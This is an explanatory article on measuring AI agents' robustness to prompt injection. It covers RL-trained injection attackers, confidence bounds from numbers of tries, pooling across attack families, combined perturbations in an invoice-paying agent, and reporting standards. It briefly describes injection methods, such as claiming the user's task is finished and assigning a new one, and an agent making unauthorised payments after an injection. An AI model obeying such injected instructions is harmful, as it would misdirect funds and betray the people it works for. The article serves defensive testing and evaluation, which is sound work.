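Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a report for the news site Help Net Security, correctly says that agents trained on the bigger collection were easier to hijack in three of four tests, but two of the three differences are only one or two tasks. The third, 19 to 11, is large, but with 40 tasks even that could be partly due to chance. The tests also compare two trained agents. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken the untrained Qwen3-4B on them, so both collections probably made that model safer than it had been.

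He and colleagues think that PISmith's collection was less useful because it repeated a few methods. Rewarding a program for every successful attack does little to encourage new methods once it has found one that works. An injection can, for example, claim that the user's task is finished and give the agent a new one, or it can list the harmful action on the agent's to-do list. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have safeguards against repetition, but these compare the wording of attacks or reward less predictable text. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its safeguard by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

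He and colleagues compared injections by method instead of wording. They had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a smaller set of basic methods. A grader rated from 0 to 1 how well this set explained injections from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after about 50 of its 250 training steps. Their own attacker, which earns an extra reward for new methods, reached about 0.60.

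These scores support the explanation but don't count methods directly. A collection can't lose methods as it grows, so a falling score must come partly from how the researchers calculate it. He and colleagues suggest that frequent methods may crowd out rare ones in the calculation.

Attackers with about 250 tries per task hijacked agents trained with the full PIPETTE system on 0% to 10% of the same 40 tasks, depending on the model. PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so this result alone does not show how much the greater variety helped.

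A tester can guard against the problem by reporting the number of distinct methods next to the success rate, as Damianakis and Psounis do.

### What a number of tries can show

If a model fails each independent try with probability p, it passes n tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

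After 300 tries without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

This limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Testing 300 paraphrases gives no limit for injections, and a sample of 300 injections may still leave out an important kind. If one kind always works but has only a 0.5% chance of being picked on each draw, there is a 22% chance that 300 draws will not include it. An attacker who knows about that kind can use it every time.

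Near copies weaken the limit because the tries are no longer independent. Suppose the 300 tries consist of ten templates with 30 slightly different versions of each, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. If the versions are only partly correlated, a common approximation for the effective number of tries is

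n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of versions per template and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the 300 tries are worth about 19, and the limit is about 14%.

Pooling results across families can also hide a problem. Suppose four families get 250 tries each and produce 0, 0, 0 and 20 failures. The pooled failure rate is 20/1,000, or 2%, but the rate in the worst family is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%. The upper limit for each of the other three is 1.2%, or 1.7% if the tester wants 95% confidence in all four results at once.

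The pooled rate is a special case of a weighted average,

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

where p₁ to p₄ are the failure rates in the four families and w₁ to w₄ are the shares of each family in the inputs that the model will meet. Pooling equal samples sets every weight to one quarter. If the family with the failures makes up 1% of real inputs, R is 0.08%, and if it makes up half of them, R is 4%. For an attacker who can choose the family, the relevant figure is at least 8%.

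Choosing the worst family after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates its failure rate. If all four families had a true rate of 2%, the worst of four samples of this size would show about 3% on average. A worst-family rate of 3% would therefore be unremarkable, but 8% is much too high for this effect to explain.

*Stratified sampling* means fixing the number of tries in each group. In this example, it reduces the standard error of the pooled rate only from 0.44 to 0.43 percentage points. Its main benefit is that rare families get enough tries. If injections made up 1% of ordinary inputs, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten.

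### A testing procedure

For an agent that reads a company's email and pays invoices after an employee has approved them, a test across families could proceed as follows.

1. Name the protected properties and give each its own failure rate. The agent should read amounts correctly, pay only approved invoices and refuse to help forge one. Adding misread amounts to unauthorised payments would produce a number that is hard to interpret.
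2. List the channels that someone can alter. The employee writes the requests and can continue the conversation, the developer sets the prompt format, and anyone can send an email or an attachment.
3. Divide each family into types according to how the perturbations work, for example with the six classes of injection in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy. The size of a change is a poor basis for the division. In Xu and colleagues' tests of one model, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points and removing a tool lowered it by 5, although each figure comes from only 19 cases.
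4. Before testing, fix the number of tries and turns, the judge, and the check that each perturbation is valid. Have people label a sample of the judge's decisions in every family, since a judge that works well on answers to questions may be poor at recognising harmful replies.
5. Sample the same number of tries from each type and remove near copies. Repeat some of the unchanged inputs to see how much the results vary by chance.
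6. Add an adaptive attacker with a fixed budget for each type that a hostile person could use, and report its results separately.
7. Test combinations of types that could plausibly occur together.

Dividing perturbations into more types increases the number of tries a test needs. With 20 types and 50 tries for each, the test takes 1,000 tries, and a type with no failures has an upper limit of 5.8% on its failure rate. Lowering that limit to 1% for every type would take about 6,000 tries in total.

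Results from random sampling and adaptive search need to be reported separately. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety research, that an open-ended search is good at discovering failures but cannot show how common they are. Adding 50 successes from a search to the results of 1,000 random tries would give a rate that describes neither the search nor the random sample.

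### Combined perturbations

Testing each family alone will miss failures that occur only when two changes are combined. For the invoice agent, an injected payment request might arrive late in a long conversation, after the employee has approved several real invoices. The agent might then treat the earlier approvals as covering the new request.

To measure this, the tester needs four conditions with the same user task: a short or a long conversation, with or without the injection. Suppose the rates of unauthorised payments are:

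| | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 0% | 2% |
| Long conversation | 1% | 12% |

If the injection and the long conversation caused failures independently, the failure rate with both would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. The remaining nine points come from combining them. A tester who tried each one separately would have found a failure rate of at most 2%.

Few studies have tested combinations across families. *Brittlebench* includes pairs of perturbations, but all of them change the wording or layout of a question. Xu and colleagues applied each of their 12 families separately and left combinations for future work. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) comes closer by keeping the model and the jailbreak text the same while varying the context in which the model receives the text. It concludes that a single success rate can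 describe robustness incompletely.

Testing every combination soon requires too many tries. Five families with six types each contain 360 pairs of types from different families, so 300 tries per pair would add up to 108,000. A tester can start with pairs that an attacker could easily produce, and with types that already caused some failures on their own. An adaptive attacker that is allowed to change several channels at once can search for other combinations.

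### Generating the perturbations

Software such as *perturber* can supply many of the simpler changes. It offers 68 perturbations in 11 families, including typing errors, look-alike letters from other alphabets, changes of layout and paraphrases. Each call applies one perturbation, and the tester combines several by passing the result of one call to the next. The order matters, because capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

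The same settings always produce the same text, except for perturbations that need a language model. Two studies of typing errors can therefore use identical errors, which makes their results easier to compare. The catalogue also marks which changes an ordinary user might make without altering the meaning. Other changes, such as invisible instructions, remain available for security tests.

The *perturber* tool's own check that its changes preserve meaning is limited. A judge model compared 313 pairs of texts, all based on only six inputs. It rated the meaning as unchanged in every pair with layout changes and in 74% of pairs with word-level changes. It also approved a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France" (the printed example is cut short). Testers therefore need to check the perturbed versions of their own questions. They also need other tools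 for escalation and adaptive attacks, because *perturber* only transforms text and does not run the model under test.

### What to report

Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and found that safety tests differ so much in their methods that their success rates are often not comparable. They propose that every safety test should state at least six things:

- which behaviour counts as harmful or forbidden
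- what the attacker can see and do
- how many attempts the attacker gets and when the test stops
- how the judge treats refusals and partly harmful replies
- how the model or defence performs on harmless requests
- the exact model version, system prompt, settings and tools

They want testers to choose several attempt budgets in advance and report the success rate per attempt, the success rate after all attempts, and how much the attempts differ from each other. Reporting the differences would help readers notice when many attempts are near copies. For conversations, a report should give the maximum number of turns and say whether each trial starts afresh and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker must complete a harmful task.

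Developers rarely publish enough to meet these rules. Ulurmak and Kurban looked for public results on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4. They found a directly reported success rate after 100 attempts for only two and estimated it for the other eight.

Ulurmak and Kurban drew the rules from a review of the literature and did not test whether following them leads to better decisions. They also leave open which families to include and how to weight them. They recommend that safety tests try reasonable variations in prompt format, but note that the evidence for large format effects comes from tests of ability, not safety.

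### Two objections

Testing more perturbation families leaves fewer kinds of attack untested. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared platform for injection tests, notes that many defences first reported as effective later proved weak against more varied attacks and datasets. Broader initial tests would probably have exposed some of these weaknesses sooner. Even broad tests will miss attacks that no tester has thought of, and a long report covering many families may give readers too much confidence.

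Testers can also estimate the chance that a particular attacker's next success will use a new method. A formula developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of methods seen exactly once by the total number of successes. If 200 successful injections include ten methods that appear only once, the chance is about 5%. The estimate applies only to that attacker. A program that keeps repeating one trick will produce an estimate near zero, even if other attackers use many others.

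A second objection is that any weights between families are arbitrary. Nobody knows what share of an agent's future inputs will contain injections, and attackers will send more of them if they work. This is a good reason not to rely on a single weighted score. If the report gives the number of tries and failures for each family, readers can apply their own weights, and the failure rate for the worst family needs no weights.

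The worst-family rate depends on how the tester divides perturbations into families. In the example with 20 failures in 250 tries, suppose the family has five types with 50 tries each, and all the failures come from one type. The worst rate is then 8% by family but 40% by type. A developer could make a model look better by merging types after seeing the results, so the tester should fix the division in advance and publish the results for each type.

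Failure rates also don't measure how serious the failures are. For the invoice agent, a 1% rate of unauthorised payments could matter more than an 8% rate of misreading messages with typing errors, particularly if the agent asks for confirmation before it pays. The company has to judge this from the likely harm of each failure.
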